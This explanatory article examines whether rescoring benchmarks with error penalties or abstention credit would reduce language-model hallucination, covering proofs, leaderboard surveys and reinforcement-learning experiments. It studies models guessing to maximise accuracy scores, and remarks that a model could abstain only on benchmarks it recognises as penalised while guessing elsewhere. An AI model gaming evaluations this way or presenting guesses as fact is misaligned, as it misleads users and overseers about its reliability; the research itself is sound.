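# Can changing how benchmarks are scored reduce language-model hallucination on its own?

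## The claim that benchmarks keep hallucination alive

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. One of their most persistent faults is hallucination, which means presenting a plausible false statement as fact. Typical examples are invented birthdays, dissertation titles and book references, which readers have little way of telling from real ones unless they already know the answer.

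On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Nature, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, replied that the letters can mean different things and that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

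The abbreviation PGGB does have real meanings. The Production Guild of Great Britain, a professional body for senior people in film and television production, uses it. In genetics, *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation among many genomes as a single graph. A chatbot that had either meaning available could have given it. Otherwise, it could have asked for context or replied "I don't know". Both count as abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer.

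Newer models have since replaced all three and get more facts right, but there are still many questions for which they could make up an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in an autumn 2026 listing of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and either got the rest wrong or abstained.

### Training, benchmarks and leaderboards

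Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post for general readers, points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. The base model learns what people tend to write, and learns facts only to the extent that they help it predict this. Post-training then turns it into a model that answers questions. In much of this stage, the model produces answers, a grading procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

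A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Leaderboards rank models by these scores, and developers quote them when they release a model. SimpleQA, for instance, consists of 4,326 short factual questions. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), error rate and abstention rate add up to 100%. The headline figure is usually accuracy alone. This amounts to binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

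OpenAI published all three figures for two of its models on SimpleQA. The last column below shows the same responses scored under a different rule, which adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for an abstention.

| Model | Abstention rate | Accuracy | Error rate | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 |
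| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many false answers. An error penalty, which deducts points for wrong answers, reverses the two models' ranking.

### Where hallucination starts and why it lasts

Kalai and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that hallucination originates in pretraining. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no such pattern. If the birthday appears in that text once or never, a base model that has learned what birthdays look like will still produce a date, usually a wrong one. They prove a version of this for an idealised setting in which the training text contains no errors, so hallucination does not come only from models repeating other people's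 mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues' other claim is about why hallucinations persist after post-training, which should remove them and does remove many. They argue that developers judge models, and techniques for improving them, by headline scores that treat abstention as failure. Under such scoring a guess can only help, since it might be right and there is no penalty if it is wrong. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A technique that makes a model more cautious tends to lower its accuracy, which gives developers a reason to leave the technique out. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that adding another hallucination test will do little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks, preferably by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

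In a short talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, makes the same two-part argument and adds that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. This does not contradict the proof about pretraining, because that proof concerns base models, and a model that abstains whenever it is unsure need not state falsehoods.

The claim that benchmarks keep hallucination alive rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of how benchmarks assign points. The Nature article also reports an experiment on four leading models, but it compared scoring rules by whether they would make an existing hallucination fix look worth adopting. Nobody in the experiment trained a model under a new rule or released one because of it. The claim that binary grading favours guessing is therefore about as secure as any in this field, but how much of the hallucination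 in today's models it accounts for is still an open empirical question.

### How much blame falls on scoring

The same authors first released their argument as a preprint in September 2025, and its abstract has the strongest wording. It describes an "epidemic" of penalising uncertain responses, which "can only be addressed" by changing how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored. Taken literally, this means that only new scoring can end the penalty for uncertainty, which is close to true by definition. It does not follow that hallucination would fall once the penalty had gone. But the abstract can also be read as making that broader claim, because just before this it attributes the persistence of hallucination to "the way most evaluations are graded" and gives no other cause.

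OpenAI was more guarded in its post of 5 September 2025. It said that hallucinations persist "partly because" evaluations set the wrong incentives, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and that the dominance of accuracy is "one reason why" advanced models still hallucinate. It was more confident about the remedy, calling better grading a "straightforward fix" and asking for all the primary metrics to be reworked. Kalai and colleagues end the later Nature version more softly, suggesting that further progress may depend "as much on what we measure as on what we build".

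In this weaker form, the claim is that techniques for reducing hallucination already exist, that current scoring discourages developers from using them, and that new scoring would remove this obstacle. The claim is modest and rather plausible, but it doesn't show that removing the obstacle would be enough to reduce hallucination.

Critics have mostly targeted a broader claim. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, take OpenAI to hold that hallucination results primarily from misaligned incentives and that revised benchmarks could largely eliminate it. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, because such a network continues patterns of words and has no access to the world those words describe. Their reading is unfair to OpenAI's argument as a whole because it overlooks the half that traces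 hallucination to pretraining, but it is a fair response to the phrase "can only be addressed" and to much of what people took from that phrase.

### Three meanings of "alone"

Whether new scoring would work alone depends on how much the word lets in. There are at least three possibilities:

(a) Published scores change, and nothing else does.

(b) Published scores change, and developers choose between models by the new scores.

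(c) The new scores also become the reward in post-training, so that the model itself learns from them.

Under (a), the score of OpenAI's o4-mini drops from 24 points to −51, but its answers stay the same. A user might switch to another model after seeing the new scores, but the rescoring doesn't make any model hallucinate less.

Under (b), a developer that has both models releases gpt-5-thinking-mini, and its users get 26 false answers per hundred questions like these instead of 75. That is a large improvement, and it requires no retraining. But a developer can only choose among models that exist, and someone had to make the cautious one first. OpenAI made it when leaderboards ranked models mainly by accuracy, which suggests that the pressure from binary grading is real but that developers can resist it. Also, with a penalty of one point for each false answer, a program that always printed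 "I don't know" would score zero and beat both models. No company would release that program, so even under (b) developers have to consider some measure of usefulness alongside the new score.

Under (c), the scoring rule acts on the model directly. Wrong answers lower the reward during training and abstentions don't, so the model shifts toward abstaining instead of answering wrongly. This is the most powerful of the three. It is also the furthest from what most people would mean by changing a benchmark, because it alters the training procedure as well as the published table.

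The proponents do not always distinguish between these. In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues mainly describe selection, which is (b). They say developers pick models by headline scores and also use scores throughout development to guide their choice of data, architectures and algorithms. Vempala says in his talk that post-training itself penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which is a claim about reward and so belongs with (c). OpenAI gives both accounts, writing in one place that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess and in another that models "will keep learning to guess".

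Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes more carefully between the signal a model receives during training, the choice among finished models at evaluation, and the product decision at deployment, where a wrong answer in medicine or law can do harm. In his view, benchmark reform affects the choice among models. It affects training only where a benchmark is also used as training material, as with GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. It does not fix the product decision. Ravikumar favours the reform but calls it "necessary, not sufficient".

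### From the scoring rule to the user

A scoring rule is a line in an evaluation program. To affect what a chatbot tells someone about PGGB, it has to work through a chain, and the chain can break at any link:

scoring rule → developer's choice or training reward → the model's sense of what it knows → the answer a user gets

The new scoring rule must first change either which model developers release or which answers they reward in training. If developers publish the new score but keep making these choices by the old one, the new rule has no further effect.

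If new scoring does push a model to abstain, the model must still be able to tell which questions it would get wrong. Otherwise it will abstain on the wrong questions, or on nearly all of them, and lose a matching share of correct answers as its errors fall. Ackermann and Emanuilov's main objection is that models lack this ability. They argue that a transformer's confidence reflects how common a pattern was in its training text and involves no recognition of ignorance, so even a model rewarded for abstaining would have no basis for deciding when to do it. They accept that benchmarks might prevent some hallucinations by nudging behaviour, but they prefer an external checker that tests each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. The success of such a checker shows that external checking works, but doesn't establish how much a model could reduce its hallucinations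 without one.

OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that judging whether it can answer a question can be easier for a model than answering correctly. In its example, a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The figures in the table partly support this view. In every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 99 and got 24 right. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had known about as much and abstained at random, it would have got about 12 right out of the 48 it attempted. It got 22. The two models differ in other respects, so this proves little, but gpt-5-thinking-mini does seem to have abstained more often on questions it would have missed. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that it had merely learned which kinds of question tend to go with the words "I don't know". That might be good enough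 for a user if it also works on unfamiliar questions.

The last step in the argument is that caution on the test carries over to ordinary use. A benchmark can state that wrong answers lose a point, but people who ask a chatbot a question almost never mention a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Caution that appears only when the prompt mentions a penalty would be of little use to them.

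Three other explanations for hallucination each imply that some of it would persist after benchmark scoring changed. First, the statistics of pretraining, which are half of Kalai and colleagues' own account, make a base model likely to invent rare facts however benchmarks are scored later. Second, the human raters and automated graders used in post-training may score a confident answer above an honest "I don't know". If they do, training would still reward guesses even if every public benchmark penalised them. Third, a company that expects customers to abandon a chatbot that often declines to answer has a commercial reason to sell one that guesses, even if it scores badly.

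## Why accuracy scoring makes guessing the best policy

OpenAI's preprint compares two hypothetical models that know the same facts. One says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure and never states a falsehood, while the other guesses. Under binary grading, the guessing model earns every point the honest model earns, plus one for each correct guess, so it will almost certainly score higher over a long test.

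Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1: under binary grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, abstaining never gives the highest expected score. They assume that a question has a finite set of possible responses, some of them abstentions, and a grader that gives each response either 0 or 1. Every abstention gets 0, and at least one other response gets 1. The test-taker knows these rules but not which responses the grader accepts, so it can only assign probabilities. The proof has four steps:

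1. The grader accepts at least one answer that is not an abstention, so the probability that it accepts some answer is 1.
2. The chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. So if the test-taker adds up, answer by answer, the probability that the grader accepts it, the total is at least 1.
3. A finite list of probabilities with a total of at least 1 cannot consist entirely of zeros. At least one answer therefore has some probability p > 0 of scoring 1.
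4. Giving that answer has an expected score of p, and abstaining scores 0 for certain, so the answer is better.

Guessing may raise the expected score only slightly. With n possible answers, the most likely one has at least a 1/n chance of being correct, or 1 in 365 for a birthday. But binary grading gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so even that small gain makes guessing the better policy.

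The proof does not depend on how a model works, so it also covers models that search the web. When a search fails to settle a question, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining. An answer that the test-taker knows to be wrong, however, scores 0, the same as abstaining. The proof does not hold where "I don't know" is the correct answer. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, is which of two people, identified only by their religion, probably planted a bomb, and the correct answer is that one cannot tell.

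The preprint calls the proof "trivial". The more important questions are how many benchmarks meet its assumptions and how much difference a penalty for errors would make.

### What a penalty changes

Let p now be the probability that the test-taker's best answer is right, and let L be the error penalty, the points that a wrong answer loses when a right one earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering has an expected score of

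p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero exactly when p > L/(1 + L). The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Binary grading is the case L = 0, where any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (The preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.) On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of one third is enough to make blind guessing pointless, though a test-taker who can rule out one option still gains by guessing among the rest.

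A scorer can get the same effect by paying for abstention: 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives back the penalty scores, so on a single test the two schemes favour the same decisions. Ravikumar gives the rule for any three rewards, crediting it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input:

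threshold = (abstention reward − error reward) / (correct reward − error reward)

This ratio also determines how the scores rank models. Choosing the three rewards therefore amounts to choosing one number, the minimum confidence at which a model should answer, and accuracy scoring sets it at zero.

Some scores that seem to discourage guessing do so only weakly. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* to test whether models "know what they know". They summarized performance with the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. They warned, with thanks to Kalai, that a model scoring below 50% still gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

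The F-score rewards even more guessing than that. If a model attempts a share A of the questions and gets a share C of all questions right, its F-score is 2C/(1 + A). Another attempt raises its expected score if the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Weaker models have a lower threshold, which is the opposite of what one would want.

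Wei and colleagues proposed the penalty score as the version without a loophole, though it requires choosing a somewhat arbitrary penalty. The habit of reporting only accuracy for SimpleQA therefore goes against what its designers wanted, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

### What the penalty does to real scores

In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini gets 24 of every hundred questions right and 75 wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22 right and 26 wrong. Accuracy scoring ranks o4-mini first for its two extra right answers, without counting its 49 extra wrong ones against it. If each wrong answer loses L points, the scores become 24 − 75L and 22 − 26L, which are equal when L is 2/49, or about 0.04. Any larger penalty ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini first, so a full point is far more than is needed to reverse the order.

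Comparing two different models is an imperfect way to measure how much guessing raises accuracy, because the models may also differ in what they know. Kalai and colleagues later tested both models on SimpleQA again, with and without an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right.

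Those figures illustrate Observation 1 in a single model. About one in eleven of GPT-5-mini's extra answers was right, which was enough to raise its accuracy above that of o4-mini, which stayed near 20% either way. The original lead of o4-mini seems to have come from guessing more often. A penalty of slightly more than a tenth of a point per wrong answer would have made GPT-5-mini's usual rate of abstention the better policy.

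Penalizing wrong answers creates another problem, because a program that always abstains can outscore real models. A model beats that program only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than the confidence threshold, which is 50% when the penalty L is 1. Both OpenAI models score lower than the program at that penalty, since their accuracy on attempted questions is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini.

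Ravikumar found the same when rescoring the eight models, all from 2024, in the original SimpleQA paper. With L = 1, GPT-4o drops from second place to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. All eight scores are negative.

This does not make the penalty a bad rule, because if a false answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a user would have been better off not asking those models those questions. The questions were also unusually hard, because Wei and colleagues had question writers keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong.

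Newer models can also meet this threshold. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, so it would score at least 36 under the same penalty. But a single penalised score still combines a model's knowledge with its willingness to answer. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing results for a range of penalties, so that readers can see how harmful errors must be before a given model is no longer worth consulting.

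### How many benchmarks use binary grading

To find out how widely Observation 1 applies, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025, covering ten benchmarks in all. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks and have three in common. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are benchmarks with their own leaderboards.

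| Benchmark | What it tests | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Science, general knowledge, multistep reasoning | Choosing the correct option |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Choosing the correct option or matching the answer exactly |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | An answer equivalent to the reference answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Choosing the correct option or giving an equivalent answer |
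| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | A patch that passes the tests |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | Meeting each instruction |
| WildBench | Real user requests | A mark from 1 to 10, given by another language model |

The first nine are binary, although IFEval combines several pass-or-fail marks into one score. WildBench, the exception, may still give "I don't know" less credit than a false answer. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" response with flaws such as factual errors or hallucinations. A grader who followed this wording literally would score an honest abstention below a hallucination, whereas binary grading would score them the same. This is an inference from the rubric, as Kalai and colleagues did not measure how WildBench's graders score abstentions in practice.

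Automated grading can add to the reward for guessing. Several of these benchmarks use a language model to grade answers against a reference, and such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Observation 1 depends on the chance that the grader accepts an answer, which can be higher than the chance that the answer is true.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have a calibration error of zero.

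Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at the summary tables that get the most attention, which is reasonable for an argument about incentives, but those tables change quickly. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and developers now advertise a different set of results.

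OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for its September 2026 model, lists 40 results. They still include the hardest version of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but most of the others are success rates on long tasks in programming, research, computer use or cybersecurity. An agent that stops and reports that it cannot finish such a task scores no better than one that submits a faulty result.

One row is called "internal hallucination benchmark", and its rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2%. But it appears to count the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, not false statements about the world, and it has no figures for competitors. A few other rows measure whether a model stays within its authorised limits when a task is impossible, which is closer to giving credit for an honest failure.

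The main table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, also from September 2026, covers seven benchmarks, none of which tests for hallucination. According to a note, the model scored zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks where its safeguards intervened, which shows that such a benchmark gives no credit for a task left undone. Declining for safety reasons differs from admitting ignorance, though, and Ravikumar argues for scoring the two separately.

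So the June 2025 finding largely holds for these two releases, although some separate leaderboards now penalise errors. But guessing can now add less to the score where models are close to perfect. OpenAI reports 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question. If the missing 4% were all failed blind guesses, and one blind guess in four succeeded, the model would have guessed on about 5.3% of the questions and gained 1.3 points. That gain is small, but GPT-6 Astra would have lost its lead without it, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is only 0.7 points behind.

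### Would a few reformed benchmarks be drowned out?

In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues expect little from extra hallucination tests because a model's good results on them may be "drowned out" by its lower scores on other benchmarks. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can fix because dropping the word has little effect on other scores. Abstaining, however, lowers a model's score on every binary benchmark where some of its guesses would have been right.

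How many benchmarks would have to change can be worked out for a simple case. Take ten benchmarks with equal weight, and suppose that on each of them a model is unsure about 20% of the questions and would guess right on a quarter of those. Guessing then adds 5 points per hundred questions on a binary benchmark. On a benchmark with L = 1, it also turns 15 abstentions into errors, for a net loss of 10. If k of the ten benchmarks carry this penalty, guessing changes the combined total by

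5 × (10 − k) − 10 × k = 50 − 15k

With three penalised benchmarks, the model still gains 5 points by guessing, but with four it loses 10. With L = 3, guessing loses 40 points on each penalised benchmark, so penalising two is enough to make guessing lose points overall. With L = 9, penalising one is enough.

The 20% affects the size of these gains and losses but not which policy scores higher. A group of equally weighted benchmarks works like a single benchmark with the average of their penalties. One test with L = 1 alongside nine binary ones is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 on all ten, which sets the threshold at 9%. The table below gives the threshold for other combinations.

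| Penalised benchmarks out of ten | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 23% | 47% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 64% |
| 4 | 29% | 55% | 78% |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Whether a single test can discourage guessing therefore depends on its penalty and on the guess's chance of being right. If one benchmark in ten has L = 1, guessing a random birthday lowers the expected total score, but a guess with a one-in-four chance still raises it. OpenAI's post is more pessimistic partly because it refers to "hundreds" of accuracy-based tests. Among a hundred equally weighted tests, a single one with L = 1 would deter only guesses with less than about a 1% chance of being right.

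The result also depends on how the scores are combined. A penalty of 9 has such a large effect on the average because it lets a benchmark's score fall as low as −900%. Giving credit for abstaining instead is equivalent within a single test, but not in an average, because it keeps each reformed benchmark's score between 0 and 100%. In the same example, guessing would then lose 5 points at a threshold of 50%, 10 at 75% and 13 at 90%, so six, four and three benchmarks respectively would have to change, instead of four, two and one.

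The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a combined score of this sort. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, describes it as a composite of ten tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on the index, with a score of 65. A developer who cares mainly about such a ranking faces roughly the trade-off in the example.

But developers can also treat hallucination as a separate requirement and refuse to release a model whose error rate is too high, whatever its average score. A single test could then decide whether a model is released. The example also assumes that the model follows one policy on all ten benchmarks. A model that could tell which benchmarks penalise errors would do best to abstain only on those and guess on the rest.

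### What the proof leaves open

Observation 1 shows that binary grading favours answering over abstaining, but not that it favours sounding certain. Wei and colleagues count a response as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, so "I'm not sure, but my best guess is Wout Weghorst" earns the same point as the bare name when Weghorst is the correct answer.

A model could therefore earn every point that guessing offers while labelling its guesses as guesses, and a labelled guess is not a hallucination in the sense of a falsehood presented as fact. Binary grading neither rewards nor penalises the label, so the confident tone of hallucinations needs another explanation. The error penalty also ignores the label, because SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as incorrect even when the model hedges. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct,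 incorrect and abstaining is a deliberate simplification, and would like benchmarks to account for phrases such as "I would guess".

The proof also concerns a test-taker who knows the scoring rule and wants the highest possible score. A language model may not behave that way, because whether it guesses depends on what its training rewarded, which the proof does not cover. If models always followed the best policy for accuracy, they would never abstain on SimpleQA. In the original 2024 results, however, GPT-4o mini left 0.9% of the questions unanswered and Claude 3 Haiku left 75.3%, although both were small models that got fewer than one question in ten right.

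## How a scoring rule gets into a model's behaviour

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Running a benchmark does not change the weights, so a score can affect behaviour only if people use it to choose between models and methods, or use it as a reward in training.

### Choosing models, methods and settings

The most visible choice, which finished model to release, can depend heavily on the penalty for errors. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained six versions of one small model on logic puzzles, each with a different error penalty, and then scored every version under every penalty. With no penalty in the scoring, the version trained without one came first, with 0.837 points per puzzle. With a 20-point penalty, the same version scored −2.36, while the version trained with a 10-point penalty scored 0.559. A developer choosing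 among these versions by score would release a different one under each rule.

Developers also use scores to make smaller choices before release, such as how large each update to the weights should be, or which of the copies saved during training to use. In a second experiment, on competition mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues kept the copies that earned the highest reward on problems held back from training. If developers choose copies by accuracy instead, this step will also favour those that guess more, even if nobody intends it.

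### When the reward copies the benchmark's check

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights directly. Its most common form for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's answer with a reference or runs the model's code, then gives a binary grade as the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Sometimes the questions come from a benchmark too. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on DeepScaleR, a public collection of 40,307 competition problems. It includes problems from Omni-MATH, one of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey.

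This overlap is the one case in which Ravikumar expects benchmark reform to affect training as well as selection, and the effects can extend beyond the task being trained. Yin and colleagues (2026), whose work Ravikumar cites, found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools they did not have, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the models having learned to produce an answer every time.

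Even in these cases, changing a benchmark's scoring rule doesn't directly change the training reward. A researcher who trains on Omni-MATH uses its problems and answers but writes the reward separately. If the Omni-MATH leaderboard began to deduct points for errors, existing training programs would still give rewards of 1 and 0 until someone edited them.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. It works like this:

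1. The model answers the same question several times, say eight.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This gives the response's advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

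Suppose the eight responses consist of one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. The table compares a binary reward with one that deducts a point for each error.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Reward with L = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (one) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Abstention (two) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |
| Wrong (five) | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |

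Under the binary reward, the update discourages abstentions and errors equally. Under the penalty, it encourages abstention on this question. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below L/(1 + L). This is the same value as the confidence threshold, but here it applies to how often the model actually gets the question right. The model doesn't have to state its confidence for this update, but to abstain in the right places on new questions, it must have some internal signal of which ones it would get wrong.

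The binary reward discourages abstention only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. If none of the eight responses is correct, all of them earn 0, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. Guessing on questions the model never gets right must therefore have another source, presumably a general habit of answering that it learns from easier ones.

### What a right-or-wrong reward does to abstention

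The best evidence on an ordinary training pipeline comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as questions with false premises or missing details. A language model classifies whether each response abstains, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

One test used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. In the first two stages, the model imitated example responses and then learned from people's preferences. These stages mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, although abstention on questions with missing context fell from the first stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

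A more widely quoted figure from the same work is weaker evidence about rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. But both had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions, without any reinforcement learning of their own. If a reward was responsible, it acted on the stronger model, and these two learned the habit from its solutions. The two models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

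Shi and colleagues measured abstention before and after reinforcement learning in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after it. The other three models abstained 1% of the time or less after training. The effect is clear, but none of the models was good at abstaining before training.

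*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with factual questions. (This is a different group from the makers of SimpleQA.) Meta's Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 15% of questions before training and on none after training with a binary reward. It got about 5 more questions right per hundred and about 10 more wrong.

### Rewards that leave room for "I don't know"

The simplest remedy researchers have tried keeps the binary reward and changes the questions. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, for example with a number missing, and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. On the other 90%, "I don't know" still earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' proof does not cover questions where "I don't know" is the right answer, and this method uses that exception.

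Abstention on unanswerable word problems rose from 1% to 81% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model reached only 4%, though it abstained far more often when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 88% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 90% to 85% for its Instruct version. On AMC 23, a harder test of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 55% to 47%.

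The evidence does not fully support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. They base it partly on Qwen2.5-7B, which also went from 1% to 94% abstention on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But the answerable test questions were all mathematical, so a model that had started declining nearly every factual question would have produced the same result. Recognising that a maths problem lacks a number is also a different ability from recognising that one doesn't remember someone's birthday.

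Wei and colleagues changed the reward itself. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. One version of each model earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which under GRPO is equivalent to 1 and 0, because the method subtracts the average and divides by the spread. The other version earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. These are the averages over the four benchmarks when the models had no documents to consult:

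| Model | Training reward | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

For Llama, the three-valued reward led to 43 fewer errors and 6 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the binary one. The abstentions were selective. If the binary version had declined 48.5% of the questions at random, it would have kept about 19 correct answers per hundred, while the three-valued version got 31. On a set of hard questions that almost no version could answer, even with documents to consult, the three-valued version abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary version answered nearly all of them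 wrongly.

Accuracy alone would still put the binary version first for both models.

Mohamadi and colleagues show how the result changes with the size of the penalty. In their puzzles, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who does which. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

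On the competition problems they used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and the trade-off was less favourable:

| Error penalty in training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A one-point penalty removed nearly half the errors and reduced correct answers by one per hundred. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but reduced correct answers by about 25.

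A model can also give an answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded this by combining the usual point for a correct answer with a Brier score, which deducts the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

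This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its true probability.

The squared gap matters because, with a logarithmic penalty, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score lower on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded penalty, such as the squared gap, avoids this problem if correctness is given enough weight.

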